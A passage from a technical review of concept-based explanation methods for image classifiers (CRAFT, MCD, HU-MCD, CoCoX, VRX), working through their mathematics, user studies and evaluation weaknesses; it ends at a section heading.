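CRAFT splits such a concept using an earlier layer. It takes the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for the concept (270 out of 2,700, for example), runs them through the network up to the earlier layer, and factorises those activations. The user can repeat this step on any of the resulting sub-concepts, which gives a hierarchy for each class.

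Fel and colleagues describe this as an automatic way to find the right level of detail, but a person still has to decide which concepts are unclear and how far back to go. The documentation for their code lists no function for splitting a concept, so users would have to program this step themselves.

Seventy-three unpaid volunteers, 36 of whom worked in machine learning, took part in two tasks that tested the splitting of concepts into sub-concepts. In the first, participants saw five crops from the same class and had to find the one that belonged to a different concept. In the second, they saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose the group it fitted better. Each participant answered 30 questions in the first task, 15 on concepts and 15 on sub-concepts, and 15 questions in the second.

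| Task | Experts (36) | Laypeople (37) | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd one out, concepts | 70.19% | 61.08% | 20% |
| Odd one out, sub-concepts | 74.81% | 67.03% | 20% |
| Chose the sub-concept | 76.10% | 74.95% | 50% |

Both kinds of group were fairly coherent. The improvement from splitting was small, and statistically significant for laypeople ($p=0.043$) but not for experts ($p=0.18$). The scores are well below the 99% that ACE reached in its own odd-one-out test, but the two tests used different images and people, so this difference doesn't show which method is better.

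Both groups clearly preferred the sub-concepts ($p<0.001$), but a sub-concept consists of crops with similar activations selected from a broader set, so a crop will usually resemble the sub-concept more than the broader set anyway. The result rules out splits that make no visual sense, but it doesn't establish that the network uses the sub-concepts separately.

### Importance from total Sobol indices

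Fel and colleagues avoid the TCAV score because the gradients of large networks are noisy, and the noise increases with a layer's distance from the output. Instead, they use a sensitivity analysis measure that Ilya Sobol developed in the 1990s. They weaken the concepts at random and measure how much of the variation in the logit each one causes.

Every concept $i$ gets a random multiplier $M_i$ between 0 and 1. At 0 the concept disappears, and at 1 it stays as it was. The rest of the network, $h$, computes the logit $Y=h\big((U\odot M)W^{\mathsf T}\big)$, where $\odot$ means that each concept's coefficients are multiplied by its $M_i$. The total Sobol index is

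$$S_i^T=\frac{\mathbb E_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathbb V_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathbb V(Y)} .$$

Here $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the multipliers except that of concept $i$. The formula takes the variance of the logit as $M_i$ changes with the other multipliers fixed, averages it over many settings of those multipliers, and divides by the logit's total variance.

The worked example for ICE had two concepts that contributed 4 and 0.75 to a logit of 4.75. With multipliers, the logit is $4M_1+0.75M_2$. A uniform multiplier has a variance of $1/12$, so

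$$S_1^T=\frac{16/12}{(16+0.5625)/12}\approx 0.966,\qquad S_2^T\approx 0.034 .$$

The concepts' shares of the logit are 84% and 16%. The index exaggerates the larger concept's lead because it squares the contributions. Squaring also removes the sign, so a concept that contributed $-4$ would have the same index as one that contributed $4$. TCAV has the opposite weakness, since it keeps only the sign.

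The index is more useful when the effect of one concept depends on another. Suppose the logit is $M_1M_2$, so a high logit requires both concepts. The total variance is $\tfrac19-\tfrac1{16}=\tfrac7{144}$. If $M_2$ is fixed, the variance from $M_1$ is $M_2^2/12$, which averages to $\tfrac1{36}=\tfrac4{144}$. Each concept therefore has an index of $4/7$, or about 0.57. The two add up to more than 1 because each includes the effect of the combination. An index that measured only separate effects would give each concept $3/7$ and assign the remaining $1/7$ to neither.

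No such interactions can occur if only global average pooling and a linear layer follow the concepts. In that case ICE's exact contributions are more informative than Sobol indices, because they keep their signs and add up to the logit. Sobol indices are easiest to justify at earlier layers, or in networks like VGG-16 with several layers after the feature maps.

To compare the Sobol index with TCAV, Fel and colleagues ranked the same concepts by each score and ran c-deletion and c-insertion tests on a ResNet50V2. They used 100,000 ImageNet photographs in each of five runs. The logit fell faster when they removed concepts in order of Sobol index than in order of TCAV score, and it rose faster when they added them in Sobol order. Both results also held when the concepts came from PCA and two other factorisations.

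However, the C-deletion test favours the Sobol index because the two rely on nearly the same operation. C-deletion sets a concept's coefficient to zero, and the index measures what happens when coefficients shrink towards zero. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) raises this objection to deletion tests for saliency maps, which favour methods that remove things in the same way as the test. TCAV scores are also a weak baseline in the last layer of a ResNet, where many concepts will tie at 0 or 1.

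### Concept maps by implicit differentiation

The coefficients measure how much of a concept a photograph contains, but not where it appears. Grad-CAM and similar methods could locate the concept if they used the gradient of its coefficient instead of the gradient of a class logit. But the coefficient comes from an optimisation that may take many steps, and tracing the gradient through all of them would be slow.

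Implicit differentiation skips the steps and uses the conditions that the finished solution must satisfy. If these conditions have the form $F(u,a)=0$ for coefficients $u$ and activations $a$, then any small change in $a$ must bring a change in $u$ that keeps $F$ at zero. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial a}=-\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a}.$$

In the example with activations $(2,0)$, the second coefficient stays at zero under small changes to the activations, and the first satisfies $F=5u_1-(2a_1+a_2)=0$. The derivative of $F$ with respect to $u_1$ is 5, and its derivatives with respect to the activations are $-2$ and $-1$. The gradient of $u_1$ is therefore $(0.4,\,0.2)$, so more activation in either channel strengthens the concept.

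A common shortcut, the pseudo-inverse, solves the equations without the constraint. It would give $u_1=(2a_1-a_2)/3$ and a gradient of about $(0.67,\,-0.33)$. The second channel would then count against the concept in the heatmap, even though it supports the concept. Fel and colleagues reject the shortcut because it ignores the constraint. They had to write their own solver because the usual NMF software doesn't return all the quantities in the conditions.

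The chain rule carries the gradient from the activations back to the pixels, so any gradient-based saliency method can produce a map for a concept. Methods that mask parts of the image work without the gradient, by recomputing the coefficients. If Grad-CAM uses the same layer as the concepts, and pooling comes directly after it, the map is a weighted sum of the feature maps, with weights proportional to 0.4 and 0.2 in the example. This map closely resembles Visual-TCAV's concept map and is no sharper, because the same receptive fields limit both.

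The default display settings hide map values below the 90th percentile. The edge of a coloured area therefore depends partly on this threshold and may not be the edge of the concept.

### The utility benchmark

Fel and colleagues then tested whether the explanations help people predict a network's output. They used a benchmark by Colin and colleagues, who had recruited 1,150 online participants to evaluate six kinds of saliency map. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's predictions and the explanations, then predicted the network's output for seven new images. The new images came without explanations, because an explanation can give the answer away, but participants could look back at the images they had studied.

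The benchmark covers three situations:

- Huskies and wolves: a network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the images showed wrong predictions, so people who simply recognised the animals did badly.
- Leaves: a network distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes. Participants had to notice details like the veins or the edge of the leaf.
- Foxes: a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and again half of the predictions were wrong.

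The table extends the earlier comparison of ACE and Grad-CAM. A value of 1 is the level people reached without explanations. One group saw a heatmap unrelated to the network, to test whether any picture would make people more attentive.

| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| CRAFT without concept maps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
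| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

CRAFT's result for huskies and wolves is impressive. Participants' average accuracy was 94% with CRAFT and 62% without explanations, and with CRAFT it had already reached 91% after the first five images. The task suits CRAFT well, since snow and grass fill whole crops and are easy to recognise. But ACE could also have shown snow and grass, and participants did much worse with it than with CRAFT, even when CRAFT's concept maps were left out.

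For leaves, CRAFT had the highest score, but it led the best saliency maps by only 0.02, or little more than one percentage point of accuracy. Groups of about 30 people are too small to establish a difference of that size. Fel and colleagues also recruited new groups of 22 to 32 people for CRAFT and ACE, but took the other scores, including the accuracy without explanations, from the earlier study. Any difference between the two sets of participants would therefore look like an effect of the explanations.

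No method helped with the foxes. Participants who saw CRAFT's explanations were right 52% of the time, close to chance, compared with 60% for those who saw no explanations. In the original study, the differences between groups on this task weren't statistically significant, so CRAFT's score is better evidence that its explanations didn't help than that they did harm.

The failure is a problem for the reasoning behind CRAFT. Colin and colleagues had suggested that saliency maps failed on the foxes because they show which regions affect a network's output, but not what the network responds to in those regions. The highlighted features looked much alike in both species, and maps helped less when the features were more similar. CRAFT was supposed to show what the network responds to, but it did no better than Grad-CAM on this task. Perhaps its crops of ears and snouts also looked too similar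 for people to tell which details mattered.

Colin and colleagues also found that saliency maps with better deletion scores were not more useful to people, and were possibly less useful. If the same applies to concepts, a good c-deletion result is weak evidence that an explanation helps anyone. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for CRAFT's usefulness than its deletion curves are. The benchmark doesn't show why CRAFT did better than ACE, because the two methods differ in their regions, grouping and importance scores. The test did not include ICE, which shares only the factorisation with CRAFT.

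### Random crops or a grid?

CRAFT's released code appears to crop images on a regular grid, although Fel and colleagues call the crops random, as do Bianchi and colleagues in their paper on ABC. Poeta (2024), in *Lab 5 Concept-based Explainable AI*, ran the code on 300 pictures of rabbits, each 256 pixels wide, with 80-pixel crops. This produced 2,700 crops, or nine per picture, which fits a three-by-three grid.

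The number of crops per picture probably follows from the sizes of the picture and the crop, since the documentation lists a setting for crop size but none for the number of crops. Nine random crops per picture would produce the same total, and Poeta's handout also uses the word "random". But Bhusal and colleagues write that FACE applies the same approach as CRAFT, which they describe as a sliding window. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* also cuts evenly spaced crops, 16 per picture.

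A grid has the advantage that repeated runs use the same crops. But if an object lies across a boundary, every run cuts it in the same place, whereas random crops would sometimes include it whole.

### Crop size, placement and the number of concepts

Bianchi and colleagues rightly object that crops of a fixed size can break up something the network recognises as a whole. In the rabbit example, each crop covers about 10% of the picture, so a rabbit that fills the frame never appears whole in a crop. NMF may then find separate concepts for ears, fur and paws even if the network responds to the whole animal. CRAFT can split a concept that is too broad but has no step for merging concepts that are too narrow. Larger crops would help with large objects but would mix small features with their surroundings.

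They also object that CRAFT places crops regardless of where the network responds. In a photograph of a golf ball on a lawn, most crops may show only grass. ICE is partly protected against this because positions with weak activations hardly affect its factorisation. CRAFT is probably less protected, because it enlarges each crop to fill the network's entire input, so a crop of grass may produce strong activations. A low Sobol index can still mark the grass as unimportant, but by then grass may have taken up several of the available concepts.

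The user has to set the number of those concepts. Fel and colleagues used 25 in their paper, while the documented code defaults to 20 and includes an example with 10. As with ICE, changing this number can change every concept. Bianchi and colleagues point out that users typically judge the number by looking at the results, which is impractical for a dataset with hundreds of classes.

Even with the number of concepts fixed, NMF has no unique solution. Fel and colleagues are reassured by the low variation between runs in their deletion and insertion tests. But two different sets of concepts could produce similar curves, so the tests don't show that a second run would find the same concepts. The factorisation also needs plenty of data, and Fel and colleagues advise users of the code to supply at least 500 images of a class.

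Some concepts are hard to name from their crops alone, and people may then see what they expect to see. Fel and colleagues suggest adding synthetic images that activate a concept's direction as strongly as possible. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) developed this further with a visualisation method called MACO, and combined it with extracted concepts in an interactive demonstration for all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The synthetic images don't depend on where CRAFT cut the photographs, so they can reveal a feature that the crops obscure, but only if NMF has found a direction for it.

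## HU-MCD: taking regions from a general segmentation model

CRAFT's square crops can cut through an object. HU-MCD (Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery) instead uses regions that follow the outlines of objects. These regions come from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network that can divide almost any photograph into objects and parts. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues introduced HU-MCD in 2025 in *Towards Human Understandable Multi Dimensional Concept Discovery*. Its way of representing and scoring concepts comes from an earlier method, MCD.

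### Concepts as subspaces

TCAV, ICE and CRAFT each represent a concept by a single direction in activation space. Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) argue in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* that this is too restrictive. A network might respond to spokes, hubcaps and tyres in different but related ways, and a single direction couldn't represent them all. In MCD a concept is a linear subspace, which contains every combination of a set of directions.

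Like ICE, MCD treats the activations at each position of the last feature maps as a separate vector. It groups the vectors by sparse subspace clustering, which writes each vector as a combination of as few others as possible and treats two vectors as similar if one helps build the other. For example, $(2,3,0)$ is twice $(1,0,0)$ plus three times $(0,1,0)$, so these three belong together, while $(0,0,1)$ does not help build any of them. K-means uses only distance, and $(1,0,0)$ is closer to $(0,0,1)$ than to $(2,3,0)$. MCD then runs PCA on each group and keeps the main directions as the concept's subspace.

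Whatever is perpendicular to all the concepts forms a remainder, the orthogonal complement. With $n$ concepts, a photograph's pooled activations $\phi$ and its logit $y$ split into

$$\phi=\sum_{l=1}^{n}\phi^l+\phi^\perp,\qquad y=\sum_{l=1}^{n}w\cdot\phi^l+w\cdot\phi^\perp+b,$$

where $w$ holds the class's output weights and $b$ is the bias. Each term $w\cdot\phi^l$ is a concept's contribution. Applying the same split at every position divides the class activation map into one heatmap per concept.

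The split is unique only if the subspaces don't overlap. Vielhaben and colleagues assume that any two of them meet only at zero, which held in all their experiments. With three or more concepts, this doesn't guarantee a unique split. For example, three distinct lines through zero in a plane meet only at zero, but a vector in that plane can be split among them in many ways.

Even exact contributions can be hard to interpret. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery in multimodal encoders* (Puścian, 2026) applied MCD to a transformer that processes images and text. For a photograph of an excavator, two concepts contributed 132 and 129 to the "vehicle" score, and two others contributed −89 and −75. These contributions largely cancelled, and the heatmaps didn't highlight the vehicle.

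### What completeness measures

The completeness score compares the concepts with the class's weights. If $w^\perp$ is the part of $w$ that lies in the orthogonal complement, the score is

$$\eta=1-\frac{\|w^\perp\|^2}{\|w\|^2}.$$

It is 1 if the concepts cover the whole weight vector and 0 if they cover none of it. Vielhaben and colleagues describe it as the fraction of the prediction that the concepts cover, but for a given photograph that fraction can be quite different. The worked example for ICE had concepts with the directions $(2,0,1)$ and $(0,3,0)$ and class weights $(1,0.5,2)$. The perpendicular part of the weights is $(-0.6,0,1.2)$, so

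$$\eta=1-\frac{1.8}{5.25}\approx 0.66.$$

Yet the concepts explained the entire logit of that photograph, because its activations had no component in the complement. A photograph with the activations $(0,0,1)$ would have a logit of 2, with 1.2 coming from the complement and only 0.8, or 40%, from the concepts.

Completeness also rises with the number of dimensions in the concept subspaces, whatever the concepts are. On average, a random subspace with a tenth of the dimensions covers a tenth of the squared weights. A completeness score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how large the subspaces are.

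Vielhaben and colleagues measured how many concepts it takes to reach a completeness of 0.5 on a ResNet-50, averaged over ten ImageNet classes:

| Method | Concepts needed | Dimensions per concept |
|---|---|---|
| MCD | 4.8 | 44.2 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 |

MCD's concepts span about 210 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions. Random subspaces of that size would have a completeness of about 0.1, so MCD finds directions that matter to the class. But PCA reaches the same completeness as MCD with only about 147 directions. MCD's explanation is shorter because it groups many directions into one concept, which helps only if people can recognise what each group stands for. Vielhaben and colleagues label the PCA row "ICE", but ICE normally uses NMF, so the comparison is also of little use for judging ICE.

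The score also depends on how the network was trained. With five concepts for "beach wagon", a ResNet-50 with older weights scored 0.89, and one trained with a newer procedure scored 0.49.

### From SAM masks to concepts

MCD's heatmaps have the coarse resolution of the feature maps, so a concept appears as a blocky area that may cover half a wheel and some road. HU-MCD uses image segments instead of feature-map positions. For each class, Grobrügge and colleagues ran SAM on 400 ImageNet training photographs. They kept the most detailed division of each photograph and ignored masks that covered less than 1% of the image.

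The classifier processes each segment separately, and HU-MCD clusters the resulting activation vectors with MCD's algorithm. The number of clusters is the average number of segments per photograph, which ranged from 11 for airliners to 20 for police vans. Unlike with ICE and CRAFT, the user doesn't have to choose this number, but SAM then determines how many concepts there are as well as where they can be. Clusters count as concepts if they contain more than 50 segments.

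To explain a new photograph, HU-MCD segments it in the same way and assigns each segment to the concept whose subspace contains the largest part of that segment's activations.

### Masking inside the network

ACE surrounds each segment with grey, and the network responds to the grey. HU-MCD avoids this by adapting layer masking, which Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, designed to make a network process only the visible part of an image. A mask that marks the visible cells passes through the network together with the image. At every convolutional layer, the technique performs three steps:

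1. It fills the hidden cells next to the visible region with the average of their visible neighbours, ring by ring, as far as the filter reaches. Without this step, the filters would respond to an artificial edge.
2. It applies the layer's filters as usual.
3. It updates the mask. An output cell counts as visible if the filter's window contained at least one visible cell.

The third step alone would make the visible region grow with every layer. In a ResNet, shortcuts add a layer's earlier input to its output. A cell stays visible after this addition only if it is visible on both paths, which limits the growth.

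Global average pooling then averages over only the visible cells. If 4 of 49 cells are visible and their mean activation is 5, ordinary pooling with zeros elsewhere would give 0.41, whereas masked pooling gives 5. A small segment therefore produces activations as strong as a large one's without being enlarged.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested layer masking on a ResNet-50 by removing more and more 16-pixel squares from ImageNet photographs in random order. Averaged over all amounts removed, accuracy was 57.7% with layer masking, 24.0% with grey fill and 18.1% with black. The network can classify scattered grey or black squares as a maze or a crossword. The gap was smaller when they removed SLIC segments instead of squares, with 54.2% for layer masking and 41.8% for grey fill.

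They also wanted to stop the network from recognising a hidden object by the shape of the hole, as it can with sunglasses. Grobrügge and colleagues have almost the opposite aim, because they want the network to use the shape of a visible segment as well as its contents. SAM's masks follow edges so closely that neighbour filling would extend a tyre's colour past its edge and erase the outline. HU-MCD therefore applies the first layer to the unmasked image and starts masking after it. In a ResNet-50 that layer has 7 by 7 filters, so a narrow band of the surroundings leaks in. HU-MCD also trims the edges of masks that cover more than a quarter of the photograph, because a large background segment could otherwise reveal the outline of the object cut out of it.

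Masking might outperform grey fill by more on other networks than it did in HU-MCD's own tests. The ResNet-50 in those tests was probably trained on images with grey patches, and grey fill does much less harm to networks trained that way.

### The user study

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with ACE and MCD in the study of 41 people in which ACE did poorly. Each person answered five questions per method, in random order, on five of the ten classes. Participants who were unsure which of the five concepts a region belonged to could select up to three, or none. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%.

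| Measure | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable and described differently from the others | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The last two rows compare participants' one- or two-word descriptions, using a standard measure of how close words are in meaning. Participants made 144 correct matches out of 205 with HU-MCD, against 88 with ACE and 64 with MCD, and HU-MCD's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p<0.001$). MCD's concepts were often recognisable one at a time, but those of a single class looked so similar that people couldn't tell them apart. So grouping directions into a few subspaces didn't make MCD's explanations easy to understand.

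The study can't separate how much of HU-MCD's success is due to its concepts from how much is due to SAM's outlines, because a clean cut-out of a wheel is easy to match with other cut-outs of wheels whether or not the classifier treats wheels as one thing. The study also left out ICE and CRAFT. In ICE's study, participants matched 74.4% of the regions correctly for a ResNet-50, without a segmentation model. The two studies used different questions and photographs, so this result doesn't show that ICE is better, but it does mean that HU-MCD's advantage over factorisation methods is unproven.

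### Deletion and insertion

For the fidelity tests, Grobrügge and colleagues used 50 validation photographs from each of the ten classes. They removed or restored concepts in order of importance and plotted accuracy against the share of pixels removed. When they removed concepts, accuracy fell faster for HU-MCD than for ACE or MCD. When they restored concepts, HU-MCD was better than MCD at some points and about equal at others.

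Measuring by pixels favours methods that outline concepts precisely. If two methods both rank the dog's head first, the one that cuts exactly around the head removes it with fewer pixels than the one that removes a blocky area, so its curve drops sooner. HU-MCD's better curves may therefore reflect better masks as much as better importance scores. ACE was also at a disadvantage because it used one TCAV ranking for the whole class, while the other two methods ranked the concepts separately for each photograph.

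### Features that cross a boundary

Like ACE, HU-MCD uses segments that don't depend on the classifier, a problem MCD had avoided. The segments come from SAM and are easy to name because SAM learned from masks that people had drawn.

For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD found a concept that consists of human hands. This is a useful warning, since a classifier shouldn't need hands to recognise a frog. But SAM would outline the hands even if the classifier didn't use them, so only the importance score can show whether they matter. If the classifier responds to fingers curled around a frog, SAM will probably put the fingers and the frog in separate segments, and the classifier then never processes them together. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the 1% limit also excludes anything smaller than about 22 by 22 pixels, which would probably include the pinholes that SPACE found in metal castings.

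Better segmentation would not solve this. Meta's *SAM 3* (2025) is roughly twice as accurate as earlier systems at finding every object that matches a short phrase or an example image, but the analyst would have to supply the phrase or image, and so would again be choosing the concepts, as in TCAV.

Grobrügge and colleagues use a completeness score to account for lost information. HU-MCD reports how much of the class's weight vector its concepts cover, whereas ACE discards segments without recording how much information is lost. The scores ranged from 0.65 for airliners, the class with the fewest clusters, to 0.79 for police vans, the class with the most. This leaves 21% to 35% uncovered, and an analyst can tell from the score that the explanation is partial.

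However, the score is a limited safeguard. It measures the size of the gap but does not show whether the missing part is a held frog, a small pore or noise. It may also be misleadingly high, since 13 random subspaces would already reach about 0.28 if HU-MCD's subspaces were as large as MCD's. The score also does not depend on the activations of whole photographs, where features that cross segment boundaries would appear. In MCD, the contributions add up to the photograph's logit. HU-MCD runs each segment through the network separately, so its contributions add up only to that segment's logit, and the segments' logits need not combine into the photograph's.

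Kumar and Ahuja (2025) tested HU-MCD and MCD on whole photographs in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*. They predicted a ResNet-50's logits for 101 object classes from the concepts alone, leaving out the orthogonal complement because users can't interpret it. They measured the error between the resulting class probabilities and the network's own on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). With five concepts per class, the error was 0.384 for HU-MCD and 0.426 for MCD. As the number of concepts grew, both errors fell, and MCD's became lower than HU-MCD's.

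One would expect this pattern if SAM's segments capture the main features well but miss some that are present in the full feature maps. The pattern doesn't prove this, because much of the error may come from applying one class's concepts to photographs of another. Kumar and Ahuja could run HU-MCD only on the ResNet-50, because layer masking requires changes to the network's architecture. It's therefore unknown whether other networks show the same pattern.

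## CoCoX and VRX: selecting regions with Grad-CAM

HU-MCD takes its regions from a segmentation model that doesn't use the classifier. CoCoX (2020), VRX (2021) and a method by Meynen and colleagues (2023) instead use Grad-CAM, a saliency map for one class, to select the regions that can become concepts. SPACE, the variant of ACE for factory photographs, selects its patches in the same way.

### Fault-lines

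*CoCoX* (Akula, Wang and Zhu, 2020) explains a prediction by comparing it with a second class. The explanation, called a fault-line, is the smallest set of concepts one would have to add to or delete from the image to make the network choose the second class. The term comes from cognitive psychology, where it refers to the features people focus on when they imagine an alternative.

Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *CX-ToM*. In their examples, changing "dog" to "thylacine" requires adding stripes, changing "toad" to "frog" requires removing bumps, and changing "goat" to "sheep" requires adding wool and removing the beard and horns. The last fault-line leaves out the legs, probably because they matter to both classes, although an importance score for "goat" alone might rank them high. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) also explains pairwise class decisions through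 automatically extracted concepts.

CoCoX finds its concepts in four steps:

1. It treats each feature map of the last convolutional layer as one instance of a possible concept. The area the map highlights in the photograph is the candidate region.
2. It computes the Grad-CAM weight of every map for every class and keeps the $p$ highest-ranking regions per class. With $C$ classes, each photograph supplies $pC$ regions.
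3. It groups the regions with k-means and removes outliers. The silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one, determines the number of clusters.
4. It uses TCAV to find out which clusters matter to which class, so that wheels, for example, don't end up among the concepts for "zebra".

Secondary accounts differ on the third step. Gupta and Narayanan (2024), in *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*, describe CoCoX as clustering image regions, while Mutahar and Miller write that it takes feature maps as examples of concepts. According to *CX-ToM*, the clusters consist of regions, but k-means compares "the spatial feature maps", not the pixels. The confusion probably arises because Akula and colleagues call these regions "superpixels". That word usually means segments of similar colour, like those from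 SLIC, but CoCoX doesn't segment by colour.

The description doesn't specify which part of the feature maps represents a region. If each region is represented by its own map, k-means compares where in the photograph a channel responded, so stripes on the left would look different from stripes on the right. If each region is represented by all channels within it, the clustering is close to ACE's.

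The second step also has a weakness in networks where global average pooling feeds the output weights directly. In these networks, the Grad-CAM weights are the same for every photograph. If CoCoX ranks channels by weight alone, as the description suggests, it selects the same $p$ channels every time, including any that hardly respond to the current photograph.

### Choosing what to add and remove

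CoCoX has one variable for each concept of the predicted class, which it may remove, and one for each concept of the alternative class, which it may add. These form the lists $\delta_{\text{pred}}$ and $\delta_{\text{alt}}$. The fault-line minimises

$$\gamma\,\max\{y^{\text{pred}}-y^{\text{alt}},\,-\tau\}+\beta\,\|\delta_{\text{pred}}\|_1+\lambda\,\|\delta_{\text{alt}}\|_1,$$

where $y^{\text{pred}}$ and $y^{\text{alt}}$ are the two logits after the change. The first term falls until the alternative class leads by $\tau$, and the other two charge a price for every concept used.

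Suppose the logits are 9 for "goat" and 6 for "sheep", $\gamma=1$, $\tau=2$, and each concept carries a penalty of 0.5. Removing the horns lowers the "goat" logit by 3, removing the beard lowers it by 1, and adding wool raises the "sheep" logit by 2.

| Change | Goat | Sheep | Total to minimise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Remove horns | 6 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Remove horns, add wool | 6 | 8 | −1 |
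| Remove horns and beard, add wool | 5 | 8 | −0.5 |

The best fault-line removes the horns and adds wool. Removing the beard as well would add a penalty of 0.5 with no benefit, because widening the lead beyond $\tau$ does not improve the objective.

CoCoX changes the activations of the last convolutional layer instead of editing the photograph, because realistic edited images are very hard to produce for varied classes. Akula and colleagues' formula for this change can't be right as printed. It multiplies the activations by a combination of the removed concepts' CAVs and by a combination of the added concepts' CAVs. If the fault-line removes nothing, the first combination is zero, so turning a dog into a thylacine by only adding stripes would set every activation to zero. The code presumably does something else, but the formula doesn't show how strongly CoCoX adds or removes a concept, and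 the choice of concepts could depend on that.

### The user study

The 2021 study tested whether explanations help people predict a network's output, a measure that Akula and colleagues call justified trust. They used a VGG-16 and 80 ImageNet classes. Participants studied 25 images with the network's predictions and one kind of explanation, then saw 8 new images without predictions or explanations. Non-experts were in groups of 12 and experts in groups of 5. One group saw fault-lines as in CoCoX. For another, a policy trained on earlier dialogues with users chose which pair of classes to compare.

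| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4% | 28.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2% | 39.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7% | 55.1% |
| Replacing image regions (CVE) | 50.9% | 64.5% |
| Fault-lines | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Fault-lines chosen by the policy | 72.1% | 74.5% |

Fault-lines beat TCAV by a wide margin, but the comparison favours them. Akula and colleagues removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand because they found no automatic way to filter them, and describe no such selection for the other methods. The study therefore measures how useful fault-lines are after a researcher has discarded the noisy ones.

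The reported standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points for non-experts who saw ordinary fault-lines is also puzzling. With 8 test images, each answer is worth 12.5 points. If the scores simply counted correct answers, their standard deviation around the 69.1% average would be at least 6 points. The reported figure may be a standard error instead.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, ran a similar study with 180 people and a VGG-16 trained on birds. Five kinds of saliency map, including Grad-CAM, were no better than giving no explanation, while TCAV was significantly better. Grad-CAM could still be suitable for selecting regions, because a map can mark the right region even if people can't tell what it shows. Grad-CAM also clearly helped people with the huskies and wolves in the benchmark by Colin and colleagues, so the result doesn't hold for every task.

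Participants' ratings differ a lot between the two studies. On a scale from 0 to 9, participants in the birds study rated the usefulness of TCAV at 7.4 on average and Grad-CAM at 1.7. Non-experts in the 2021 study gave both 3.2. The two studies used different photographs and people, but a gap that appears in only one of them is a poor basis for ranking explanations.

### VRX: a filter in front of ACE

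Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2021) introduced VRX (visual reasoning explanation) in *A Peek Into the Reasoning of Neural Networks*, partly because ACE's top concepts for 50 photographs of ambulances lay mostly on the background. They attribute this to the small number of photographs, although ACE's original experiments also used 50 per class.

VRX computes a Grad-CAM map for the class, sets pixels to zero where the map is below a threshold, and runs ACE on what remains. As evidence for this filter, Ge and colleagues present a figure in which the top three concepts for "ambulance" lie more clearly on the vehicle with the filter than without it. They don't measure how much the filter contributes to their later results.

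Concepts on the vehicle aren't necessarily more faithful to the network. If the network relies on the road to recognise ambulances, ACE correctly identified the road as a concept. Grad-CAM has no information about which pixels are foreground, so a filter that works properly should keep any background the network uses to recognise the class.

The filter may also introduce new errors. The Grad-CAM map is as coarse as the feature maps, so its edge can run through the middle of a door or a wheel. The filter makes the photograph uniform outside that edge, so SLIC will tend to cut along it.

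### Concept graphs and a second network

VRX represents both the parts of an image and how they are arranged, while most concept methods represent only the parts. It segments a new image at several resolutions, passes the segments through the classifier, and compares their features with the average features of each concept. A segment counts as a detected concept if its features are close enough to that concept's average (the wording in the paper is "larger than a threshold", evidently a slip). VRX uses a placeholder for any concept it doesn't detect.

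VRX represents the concepts of each class as a graph. The paper's examples use four concepts per class, which gives 12 connections, one in each direction between every pair. Each connection holds the positions of its two concepts and a trainable number $e^c_{ji}$, which sets how much concept $j$ influences concept $i$ for class $c$. VRX builds one graph per class for every image, so it also searches a photograph of a fire engine for ambulance concepts.

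A second network, the graph reasoning network, processes these graphs. In its simplest form, each layer updates the features $f^i$ of concept $i$ by

$$f^i_{k+1}=W_1f^i_k+\sum_{j}e^c_{ji}\,W_2f^j_k,$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned matrices shared by all concepts. The full version also attaches the position data to each term of the sum. After three layers, a small network combines the graphs of all classes into a prediction.

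The second network learns to imitate the classifier, not to classify correctly, so it should repeat the classifier's mistakes. It is trained on 400 images per class to minimise the absolute difference between the two networks' normalised outputs. Ge and colleagues randomly mask a detected concept in the training images so that the second network also learns how the classifier's output changes when a concept is missing. The contribution of a concept or connection is its final value multiplied by the gradient of the class score. This contribution can be negative, which lets VRX explain why the classifier did not choose a class.

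A surrogate can match a classifier's outputs without computing them the same way. Kumar and Ahuja note that testing whether concepts are faithful requires a surrogate that computes the output from them, and that simplifying the model for interpretability reduces faithfulness. VRX's surrogate receives the positions of the parts directly and may rely on them more than the classifier does. In ACE's stitching experiment, a network recognised many classes from parts scattered at random, so for those classes an arrow between "wheel" and "ladder" could describe the surrogate better than the classifier.

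### Repairing 119 mistakes

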